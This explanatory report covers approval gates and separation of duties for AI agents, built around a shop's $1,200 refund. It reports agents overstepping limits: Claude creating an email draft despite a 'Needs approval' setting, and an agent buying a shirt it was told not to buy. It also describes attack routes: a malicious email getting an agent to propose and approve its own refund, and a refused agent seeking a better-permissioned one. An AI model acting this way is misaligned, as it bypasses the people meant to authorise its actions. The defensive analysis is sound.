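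Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data agents read, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo policies and expansions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

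Those agents used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the absolute benefit is smaller for models that resist attacks better. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as a false complaint that leads to a refund the policy allows.

An organisation can add permanent rules that Progent checks before the task's policy. The task's policy can't override a permanent "forbid", but it can't narrow a permanent "allow" either, so the result isn't quite the intersection rule. An organisation that wants the intersection can get it by using permanent rules only to forbid.

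*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient isn't a family member, the system asks the user. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, whereas Progent would block it. AgentSpec therefore suits known dangers, such as a command that deletes files, better than tools nobody has assessed.

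Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For agents that control a robot arm, the abstract reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules catch, so they would have missed about 29%. But the results section gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened, which would make it the recall and mean that they missed only about 4%. The paper doesn't resolve the difference. Either figure applies to robot tasks and shouldn't be generalized to all automatically written rules.

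One rule did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as dangerous. Another banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A reviewer could easily have spotted the ban on pouring, but the kettle mistake is harder to spot because nothing in the rule looks wrong.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) moves more of this work to before the agent runs. A model proposes rules, a solver searches for situations in which the rules would break a stated security requirement, and an administrator confirms the result. The solver can check only the requirements it is given. While the agent runs, a model must still judge some of the facts that the rules use, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

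### What existing systems offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They looked for low user effort, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, meaning the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. Twelve systems aimed for low effort, 11 for formal rules and 12 for deterministic enforcement, but Michael and Roesner concluded that none fully combined the three. They judged AC4A and Prudentia to be the closest, but AC4A doesn't define its rules formally, and Prudentia asks the user too often.

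That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the survey's own lists place one system, FORGE, under all three aims. Progent also seems close to meeting all three, since a model writes its policies and few changes need approval, but the survey doesn't list it as low-effort. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. Most either asked the user often or let a model decide with little explanation. Claude once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Claude Cowork offered no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and could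 open Gmail there, although chat mode needed approval for the same access.

These companies may have changed their products since then, and Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the code. The Claude example is a reason for the shop to test what a setting does before relying on its name. An unsent draft is harmless, but the shop would need to know whether "Needs approval" also allows a refund without approval.

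## When must someone other than the user approve?

A support worker can be the wrong person to approve an agent's action even if they review it carefully. They may lack the authority, as with a refund above their $200 limit. They may gain from the action, for example if they asked the agent to refund a friend's order. Someone may have deceived them, perhaps with photographs of damage copied from another complaint. Or they may not know how the action affects other people. For example, a worker who approves deleting a duplicate customer record may not know that the accounts team needs it to collect an unpaid bill.

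A second approver fixes some of these problems better than others. If the finance manager looks at the same copied photographs, they will probably be deceived too, so they need evidence from a source other than the customer, such as the warehouse's record of the returned goods.

A small outage at AWS in December 2025 shows why the user's approval may not be enough. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, according to The Decoder. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool. AWS told The Stack that Kiro, its coding agent, asks for authorization by default. But that request goes to the engineer, so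 it doesn't protect against an engineer's own role being too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack notes that it didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### From bookkeeping to computer security

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. Accountants used it long before computers. In a well-run office, the clerk who records the bills doesn't sign the cheques that pay them, so neither the clerk nor the signatory can pay an invented supplier alone. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design rules include a related principle, that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key.

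In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought accountants' separation of duties into computer security. They argued that military systems mostly aimed to keep secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. In one of their examples, different people authorise a purchase, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so a false payment leaves a mismatch unless several people collude. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the paper prompted a workshop that October, co-sponsored by part of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST).

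Separation of duties is now control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. It requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to separate, and to define access permissions that support the separation. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, but advises in its discussion of the control that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit.

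NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. The shop's approval screen might stop the support worker from approving a $1,200 refund, while the payment provider's website lets the same worker issue one directly. The control reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", so it does much less against a worker and a finance manager who plan a theft together.

### Setting limits and approving single actions

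An administrator can set limits in advance or approve individual actions as they arise. Products often use the word "admin" for both jobs.

In GitLab's tool governance, the owner of a group of projects decides whether each tool runs freely ("allow"), needs approval ("ask") or is blocked ("deny"). A project's maintainers can tighten the group's rule but can't loosen it. For example, they can change a deletion tool from "ask" to "deny" but not to "allow". If the service that looks up these rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

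GitLab's "ask" setting shows the prompt to the person using the agent, so a developer who asks the agent to delete something also approves the deletion. An administrator who chooses "ask" guarantees that someone will answer the prompt, but doesn't add a second person. The administrator can rule out the deletion only by choosing "deny".

An organisation that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can install a policy on every developer's machine that the developer's own settings can't override. The sample policy in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* blocks the agent from reading files that usually hold passwords, turns off the mode that skips permission checks and ignores developers' own permission rules. For a few settings, a developer's stricter choice also applies. For example, a developer can switch off one of the agent's tools even if the organisation allows it.

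Such policies can fail to apply without anyone noticing. When a machine receives policies from several sources, such as a central console and a local file, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked one and ignores most of the others without a warning. An administrator who adds a "deny" rule to the local file may wrongly believe it is in force. The status command shows which sources Claude Code used and skipped, and a separate setting makes it combine them.

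A limit set in advance works at any hour and requires no extra work per call, but it can't take account of the details of each case. The shop can't write a rule that recognises every legitimate $1,200 refund, so it needs an administrator to approve such refunds individually, an arrangement Agno calls "User Triggers, Admin Authorizes".

### A $1,200 refund

A choir bought twelve concert jackets for $1,200, but they arrived in the wrong colour. The choir has sent them back, and the support worker asks the agent to resolve the problem.

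1. The agent proposes a refund of $1,200 to the card that paid for the order. The amount is above $200, so the runtime holds the call for two answers.
2. The support worker sees the exact order, amount and card, and confirms that this is the refund they meant. This catches a wrong order number or an extra zero, but doesn't release any money.
3. The runtime sends the same saved call to the finance manager, together with the warehouse's record of the return.
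4. The finance manager signs in with their own account and approves the amount.
5. The runtime checks who gave each answer, confirms that nothing has changed, and sends the refund once.

If the support worker tries to give the second answer, the runtime rejects it because the worker isn't in the finance role. But a check on roles alone would miss a finance manager who asks the agent for a refund and then approves it. The runtime also has to compare the two people:

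```
may_approve(person, request) =
    person belongs to the pool for request.amount
    and person is not request.requester
    and person signed in with their own account
```

*ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, applies this rule to publishing, so even someone with reviewer rights can't approve a version they wrote. The software enforces the rule where it changes the document's status, so a faulty or altered screen can't bypass it. The shop should do the same, because hiding the "approve" button from the support worker doesn't stop them from sending the approval another way.

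Agno's documentation is unclear about whether a tool marked for both user confirmation and admin approval needs a separate answer from each person. According to the *Approval* page, marking a tool for approval automatically turns on the confirmation setting, and the page's example with both markings has a single pause that an admin resolves. A developer who wants two separate answers should test that the tool call stays on hold after the first.

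### Pools, thresholds and absences

If only one finance manager can approve, refunds stop whenever that person is ill. Agno therefore sends requests to a pool of designated approvers, any of whom can answer. The shop might set up its pools like this:

| Refund | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Up to $200 | The support worker |
| $200.01 to $5,000 | The support worker and one person from finance |
| Above $5,000 | The support worker and two people from finance |

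People can split a large refund into several small ones, so the gate should keep a running total for each worker as well as each order. With only a per-order total, a dishonest worker could avoid the gate by spreading small refunds over many orders.

Requiring two people from finance in the bottom row makes theft harder, because three people would have to cooperate. It may also catch more mistakes. If each approver independently notices 70% of bad requests, both miss only 9%. But if the second approver sees that a colleague has already agreed and doesn't look closely, the share missed could stay close to 30%. Hiding the first approver's answer until the second has responded helps keep their judgements independent.

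Two-person approval also makes absence a bigger problem. Suppose each approver is away one day in ten, independently of the others. If a request needs only one approver, the shop can't get approval on 10% of days with a single approver, or on 0.1% with a pool of three. If every request needs two approvers, too few are available on 2.8% of days with a pool of three and on 19% with a pool of two. A finance manager who makes a request can't approve it, so the pool for that request has one fewer person.

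When nobody answers, the request can go to a deputy the shop named in advance. It shouldn't return to the support worker, however long the customer has waited, because a refund can nearly always wait until morning.

Some work can't wait for approval, such as repairing a checkout page that crashed at three in the morning. Many organisations keep an emergency route for this, often called "break-glass" access. A named person can act alone with a separate credential that expires quickly. The system alerts colleagues at once, and someone else reviews the actions the next day. The agent must not be able to use this credential, or it could treat any blocked task as an emergency. Any responsible person should be able to stop an agent alone, because a mistaken stop usually does much less harm than a mistaken payment.

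### Keeping the agent out of the approver's role

If an agent's credentials also work on the approval service, an attacker can use a malicious email to get the agent to propose a refund and then approve it. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for giving agents access to an application's tools, requires that an agent's credentials not be sufficient to approve a high-risk change. By default, OpenPort turns each change the agent requests into a draft, which a person approves or rejects through a separate administrative interface.

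OpenPort's rule separates credentials, but this doesn't by itself stop one person from both requesting and approving an action. If the support worker also had an account on the administrative interface, they could request a refund through the agent and approve it there without breaking the rule. The shop would still need to check that the requester and the approver are different people.

OpenPort also lets an administrator set a limited period in which chosen tools run without individual approval. A request to use a high-risk tool must include a written justification and any safeguards the administrator requires, such as a fingerprint of the expected effects. The agent can supply all of these itself, so no person reviews individual actions during that period. The protection comes from the list of tools and the expiry time.

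A separate credential also helps little if the agent can operate the approver's computer. Suppose the finance manager's personal agent controls a browser that is already signed in to the approval screen. That agent could press "approve". For large amounts, the approval service should require something the browser session can't provide, such as a confirmation on the manager's phone.

Some designs use a second agent as the approver. Jing cites Microsoft guidance recommending separate agents at compliance boundaries, where, for example, one agent prepares a financial transaction and another validates it. Jing also cites an industry analysis opposed to letting agents approve one another's requests, because an agent can then get its own request approved by passing it through another agent.

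The objection is right about approval, because a second agent doesn't add an independent person who can refuse. The shop's two agents might run on the same model, read the same deceptive email and take instructions from the same developer. The second agent may still be useful as a check, for example by catching an arithmetic mistake.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to test such arrangements. They look for each smallest group of parties that can cause an action without needing a decision from anyone outside the group. A second approver adds no separation if the first party can change the approver's rules, produce the inputs it accepts, switch it off or go around it. For the $1,200 refund, the shop's list might be:

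- the support worker and the finance manager, by the normal route
- the developer, who can edit the $200 limit and send a refund
- the IT technician, who can reset the finance manager's password and sign in as the manager, if the technician can also submit a request from another account.

The last two groups contain one person each, so the shop doesn't really have two-person control. Wu and colleagues analysed a model of their own company's security protocol and found that the normal route needed five independently controlled parts of the system, but a route that replaced a certificate needed only three. The method isn't guaranteed to find every hidden route.

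Snowflake, a data platform, closes some of these routes. Its *Multi-party Approval* requires every approval policy to include a rule that protects the policy itself, so one compromised administrator can't switch it off. The same rule covers the sign-on settings that determine who can log in as an approver, and password resets can require approval too. With such a rule, the developer at the shop would need a colleague's agreement to raise the $200 limit.

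An agent that is refused might also look for another agent with wider permissions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) forbids this and requires the software to check permissions again at every handoff between agents. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, lets an agent give permissions to the helpers it creates but never to itself. It also reserves some approvals for people.

### What the audit record must hold

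If the choir's treasurer later complains that no refund arrived, or an accountant asks why the shop paid it, someone has to reconstruct the decision. A useful record of the refund might look like this:

```
request     R-5531: refund $1,200, order 2207, card used for the order
proposed    support agent, key 12, for support worker 7, 10:02
policy      version 31: above $200, so finance must approve
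confirmed   support worker 7, 10:03
notified    finance pool, 10:03
approved    finance manager 2, 11:40
executed    E-9014, success, 11:40
```

The record lists the agent, the requester and the approver separately. A log that contained only "refund issued by support agent" would identify the program but not the people responsible. Zhu and colleagues require the approver's identity to have its own field. Each execution must also refer to exactly one recorded draft, so an auditor who finds a payment without a draft knows that it bypassed the process.

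AWS also recommends recording both when the approver was notified and when they responded. If finance managers regularly approve large refunds three seconds after being notified, they probably aren't reading the requests. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) adds to the record a snapshot of the data and the rules that passed or failed, so that an auditor can rerun the policy decision and get the same answer. The agent's explanation can accompany this record but can't serve as authorisation.

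Developers also keep traces, which record every model call and tool call with its duration and the amount of text it used. A trace helps a developer see why the agent chose the wrong order. Agno stores traces and audit records in separate tables. It gives 30 to 120 days as the typical life of a trace, but advises keeping audit records for the lifetime of the product. If the shop mixed the two, it would either delete evidence of approvals too early or pay to store debugging data for years.

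The audit record should include refused requests as well as approved actions, because a series of refusals can be the first sign that someone is testing the gate. Agno describes the record as a log of approved actions, while OpenPort also requires records of refusals and failures.

The record needs protection too. In OpenPort, the agent's credentials can't read the audit log, and Zhu and colleagues recommend storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. They keep passwords and access tokens out of the log and advise against copying whole requests into it. The shop could record the amount, the order and a fingerprint of the exact call, and leave the customer's letter in the support system.

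### What a second approval costs

The choir waited more than an hour and a half for an answer that took the finance manager perhaps two minutes to give. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review of purchases and bids above a set value, and acknowledges that the review makes the system slower and harder to scale.

The earlier calculation of when to ask can also show whether that cost is worthwhile. Suppose again that 3% of refunds are wrong, the shop recovers 30% of the money lost on a wrong refund, and the support worker notices 70% of the wrong ones. For a $1,200 refund, an expected loss of $7.56 remains after the worker's check. A finance manager who notices 70% of what the worker missed reduces that loss by $5.29. If the manager's time and the delay cost $5, a second approval is worthwhile only for refunds above about $1,134.

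The shop's $200 threshold looks far too low by this calculation, which assumes an honest worker who sometimes makes mistakes. A worker who is stealing, or whom a customer has completely deceived, stops none of the bad requests. In that case, with the other numbers unchanged, the calculated threshold falls to about $340. The right threshold depends heavily on how much fraud the shop expects, and the shop may not have a good estimate until some fraud has occurred.

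An easier option for some payments is a clearance period, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends. The shop could schedule the refund for the next day and let finance cancel it before then. Ordinary refunds would go out without anyone having to respond. But a bad refund would also go out if the finance team were away, so this suits moderate amounts better than large ones.

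Approvers who lack context add delay but little protection. A finance manager who sees only "Refund $1,200 on order 2207?" can't tell whether the customer returned the jackets. The manager should also see the order and warehouse records, taken directly from the shop's systems, because a summary written by the agent could repeat any false information that misled it.

People who wait for approvals also push for exceptions, and users of Anthropic's coding agent can write their own. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and most of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These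 users were skipping their own approvals, so the figures don't measure pressure on a finance manager, but the motive is similar.

An administrator can turn off such shortcuts, but will then get more requests for official ones. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work if each is limited to a specific command, set of arguments or resource, and if someone can review and revoke it. It advises against approving all future actions of one type. Suppose the jacket supplier sent the wrong colour to forty choirs. If the finance manager approved all refunds this month, unrelated refunds would also skip the manager's review. The manager could instead approve refunds for that jacket until Friday, up to the price each choir paid and $50,000 in total.

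## What do laws, payment rules and standards require?

The shop set its own $200 limit and picked its own approvers, and some public rules also affect those choices. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, but that requirement doesn't apply until December 2027. An EU payment rule already ties a customer's consent to one amount and one recipient. Payment companies and standards bodies have also published voluntary rules.

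### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The developer must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
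- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

An overseer could have all these abilities without approving any action in advance, so Article 14 doesn't generally require an approval gate. It does require safeguards that match the system's risk, autonomy and context, and a gate may be the sensible choice when nobody can undo an action. If a hiring agent starts emailing rejections to 400 applicants, an overseer with a stop button might halt it after 50, but those 50 people will already have received their rejections. If the runtime holds the emails for approval, the overseer can still change the decisions.

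The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An approval gate that sends each request to whichever employee is online could fail to meet this requirement, even if someone always answers.

Article 14 comes close to requiring admin approval for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people by comparing features such as their faces with a database. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. For example, where the law allows a stadium to check faces against a list of banned fans, one guard's confirmation wouldn't be enough to turn a visitor away. The two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national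 law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to identify the people who verified the match and to record the times of use, the database and the input that produced the match. For other high-risk systems, it requires automatic logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but doesn't mention approvers' names. Article 26 requires the organisation to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

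*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. This is a good reason to log who approved what and when, but the legal claim is less certain because Article 12 expressly requires the names of the people involved only for biometric systems.

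### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 would have applied to the first group of systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. The new dates, which also cover Articles 12 and 26, are:

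- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and needs an outside safety assessment.

A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

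The amendment gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready by then, the one on quality management. A company designing an oversight screen in December 2026 can read what Article 14 requires, but has no finished EU standard that explains how to build the screen.

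### Most office agents are not high-risk

The shop's agent won't fall under Article 14 even in 2028, because looking up orders, drafting replies and issuing refunds aren't on the list of high-risk uses. Ordinary email, scheduling and expense claims aren't on it either. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses listed within each area count.

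The list covers systems based on their purpose, not on what their tools can do. It includes an agent that ranks applicants for a weekend job but not one that can move $1 million between a company's own accounts. The shop therefore can't use the criteria it sorted its tool calls by, such as money and reversibility, to tell whether Article 14 applies.

A new task could bring the shop's agent under the list. If the agent began assigning complaints to support workers according to their individual behaviour, it would fall under the employment entry. It would also be covered if it scored customers' creditworthiness, although the list exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

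Adding a human approver doesn't remove an AI system from the high-risk list, because human involvement can't change what the system is for, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. Human involvement can help a developer show that the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, which may qualify for an exemption if the system doesn't profile people. Dividing a hiring agent into several smaller agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either, because the draft assesses linked agents together when they serve one high-risk purpose.

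Companies that sell general-purpose agents have more reason to worry, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its seller presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An office agent advertised for "any task in your business" could qualify, even if nearly every customer uses it for email. Excluding hiring decisions in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes that use. A customer who gives an ordinary agent a high-risk purpose can also take on the developer's duties. The guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators and companies will probably follow them.

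### Consent to one amount and one payee

EU payment law is much more specific about what a person agrees to. When a customer makes an electronic payment remotely, the payment provider must link the customer's authentication to a specific amount and a specific payee, as the European Banking Authority explains. The name for this is dynamic linking. It binds payment providers, and it has four parts, set out in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of Regulation (EU) 2018/389:

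1. The provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The provider accepts the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

If a customer confirms a €90 payment to the shop and malicious software changes it to €900, the code stops working. The shop's runtime applies the same check to a refund when it compares fingerprints before sending the money. The payment rule is a useful legal precedent for approval gates because it ties approval to the content the person saw and requires a new approval if that content changes. Providers must also protect the information on the payer's screen, because otherwise the customer could see €90 while using a code for €900.

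The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the text doesn't mention each payee's share. If the shop approved €1,000 for one supplier and €200 for another, swapping the amounts would change neither the total nor the payees. A gate that approves batches should therefore fingerprint each payee together with the amount they are due.

Dynamic linking has a larger gap as a model for agents. The code is tied to the amount and the payee but not to the goods, so it would still be valid if an agent ordered the wrong boots from the right shop at the right price. Emails and deletions have no amount or payee, so their approvals would have to be tied to other details, such as an email's full text and recipients.

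### Signed mandates for purchases by agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a voluntary technical standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two digitally signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate secures what the agent is buying, and the Payment Mandate secures the payment for it. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check which key signed a mandate and whether the mandate has changed since.

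AP2 works inside a separate system for finding goods and placing orders. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is one such system, and its *AP2 Mandates* explains how to use the two together. The Checkout Mandate must contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signed authorisation. The buyer's side signs over the merchant's signature, so neither side can easily claim later that the terms were different. The records must also last, because UCP treats them as stored evidence of the user's consent.

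Suppose a customer's agent orders boots while the customer is present. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes the steps after the customer signs. The service that holds the customer's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment credential. The merchant then checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it created, and starts the payment. Receipts for the checkout and the payment complete the record. If the customer later complains that the boots are the wrong size, the Checkout Mandate shows which size they signed for.

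AP2 also allows purchases while the customer is away. The customer signs limits in advance, such as which merchants and items are acceptable. PayPal gives a budget, product categories and timing as examples. It also says the Payment Mandate shows the card issuer that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. Signed limits are weaker evidence than approval of a specific purchase, because they can show that the purchase was within the limits but not that the customer wanted that particular item.

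An advance mandate is also hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, because "up to €100 from any of these five shops" doesn't specify one amount or one payee. Where the EU rule applies, the payment provider would presumably need a new confirmation from the customer, or a legal exemption, before transferring the money.

### What a mandate can't settle

Shlomit Wagman, founder of Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to make judgements. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

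The loss could fall on the user, the company behind the agent, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider. Wagman argues that no current rule decides who bears it, and suggests assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Existing card dispute processes may still provide a remedy in some cases, but a signed mandate could weaken the user's position because it is good evidence that they authorised the spending.

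Adding conditions to the mandate would solve part of the problem. Wagman suggests conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", an approval boundary that the customer writes. That would have stopped the flight booking, but not the booking of the badly placed hotel. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, it required the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that requirement to disappear and thinks it should, since an agent that always asks is only "a faster checkout button". For a $5,000 holiday, though, checking the dates before paying is worth the small effort.

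A different dispute arises when the user never authorised a purchase. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article from *The Conversation* that appeared in *Fortune*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has the user's instruction. Each record is accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used an access token that the user approved weeks earlier, while the instruction not to buy stayed with the agent's provider.

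The article proposes translating each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve these limits before the agent starts, when a misunderstanding is easiest to fix, but the user has to notice any mistakes in the translation.

### Standards on where the decision belongs

According to Jing, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, requires application logic or a policy engine, rather than the model, to enforce access decisions for agents' actions. A $200 refund limit that exists only in the prompt would fail this requirement, however well the model obeyed it, while code that checks the amount against the limit would pass. The standard isn't law, but a customer could make compliance a condition of a contract.

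Jing also describes a draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that would give agents permissions only when they need them, for a limited time and a declared purpose. The declaration creates a record before the agent acts, which an auditor can compare with what the agent did.

NIST's general security catalogue includes separation of duties and a control called AU-9, which protects audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would direct NIST to find or write standards for checking that an agent has its user's authority and for recording what the agent does in a form that others can audit. The bill would generally require agents acting for users to keep records in real time. But as the Fortune article points out, it doesn't expressly require records that connect across companies,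 so the shirt dispute could remain unresolved.

### How the rules compare

The EU rules and AP2 differ most in whom they ask and how precisely they define what that person agrees to.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must approve | What the approver must see | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Law, but these duties start in 2027 or 2028 | Nobody for each action, but trained overseers must be able to step in | Enough to understand, monitor and interpret the system | Automatic logs of relevant events |
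| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 | Two qualified people, with exceptions | Enough to verify the match | Times, database, matched input and who verified it |
| Dynamic linking | Binding on payment providers | The payer | Amount and payee | Not specified in the rule itself |
| AP2 | Voluntary | The user, for each purchase or in advance | The full checkout, or the limits they sign | Signed mandates and receipts |

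OWASP's requirement covers only what enforces a decision after someone has made it, so the shop could meet the requirement and still let the support worker approve a $5,000 refund alone.

None of these rules requires the finance manager's approval for the choir's $1,200 refund. Dynamic linking and AP2 protect the payer, and neither requires a second approver inside a business. The biometric check does require a second person, but to prevent mistaken identification, not theft. The shop has to base its two-person rule on accounting practice and its own estimate of the risk.

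The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short for payments. If the choir's accountant questions the refund eleven months later, a shop that deletes its logs after six months couldn't show who approved it.

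## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked?

An approval gate protects the shop only if the approver notices when a request is wrong. The shop's calculations assumed that approvers notice 70% of bad requests. In experiments, people caught about 9% to 76%, depending on what they saw and what else they were doing.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study with Claude Code. They worked in an environment built for the study and approved or rejected commands as the agent asked to run them. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

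Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many actions, but it may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing was random. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, the drop would overstate the effect of fatigue.

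Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from other work.

Anthropic published the experiment in an article announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default, so the company had a reason to want manual review to look weak. The testers had none of their own files or money at stake, and a developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The programmer Simon Willison accepted the point about fatigue but wanted more independent confirmation of the article's security claims.

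The article also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. Claude Code's ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at about that rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to reject a clearly dangerous command than a safe one.

A catch rate this low would change when the shop should ask. With a 70% catch rate, asking about a refund was worthwhile above about $34. Under the same assumptions, the threshold rises to about $175 with a catch rate of 13.6% and about $476 with a rate of 5%. A support worker may do better than the testers, because a refund is easier to understand than a shell command.

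### What users do with prompts at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August article. Anthropic put the figure at 93% in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. If only 1 command in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it's dangerous. The gap between that rate and the 3% for commands is therefore weak evidence that people are better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

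Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. Nearly half of command-line users had written broad standing rules by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle these requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of working faster.

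The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

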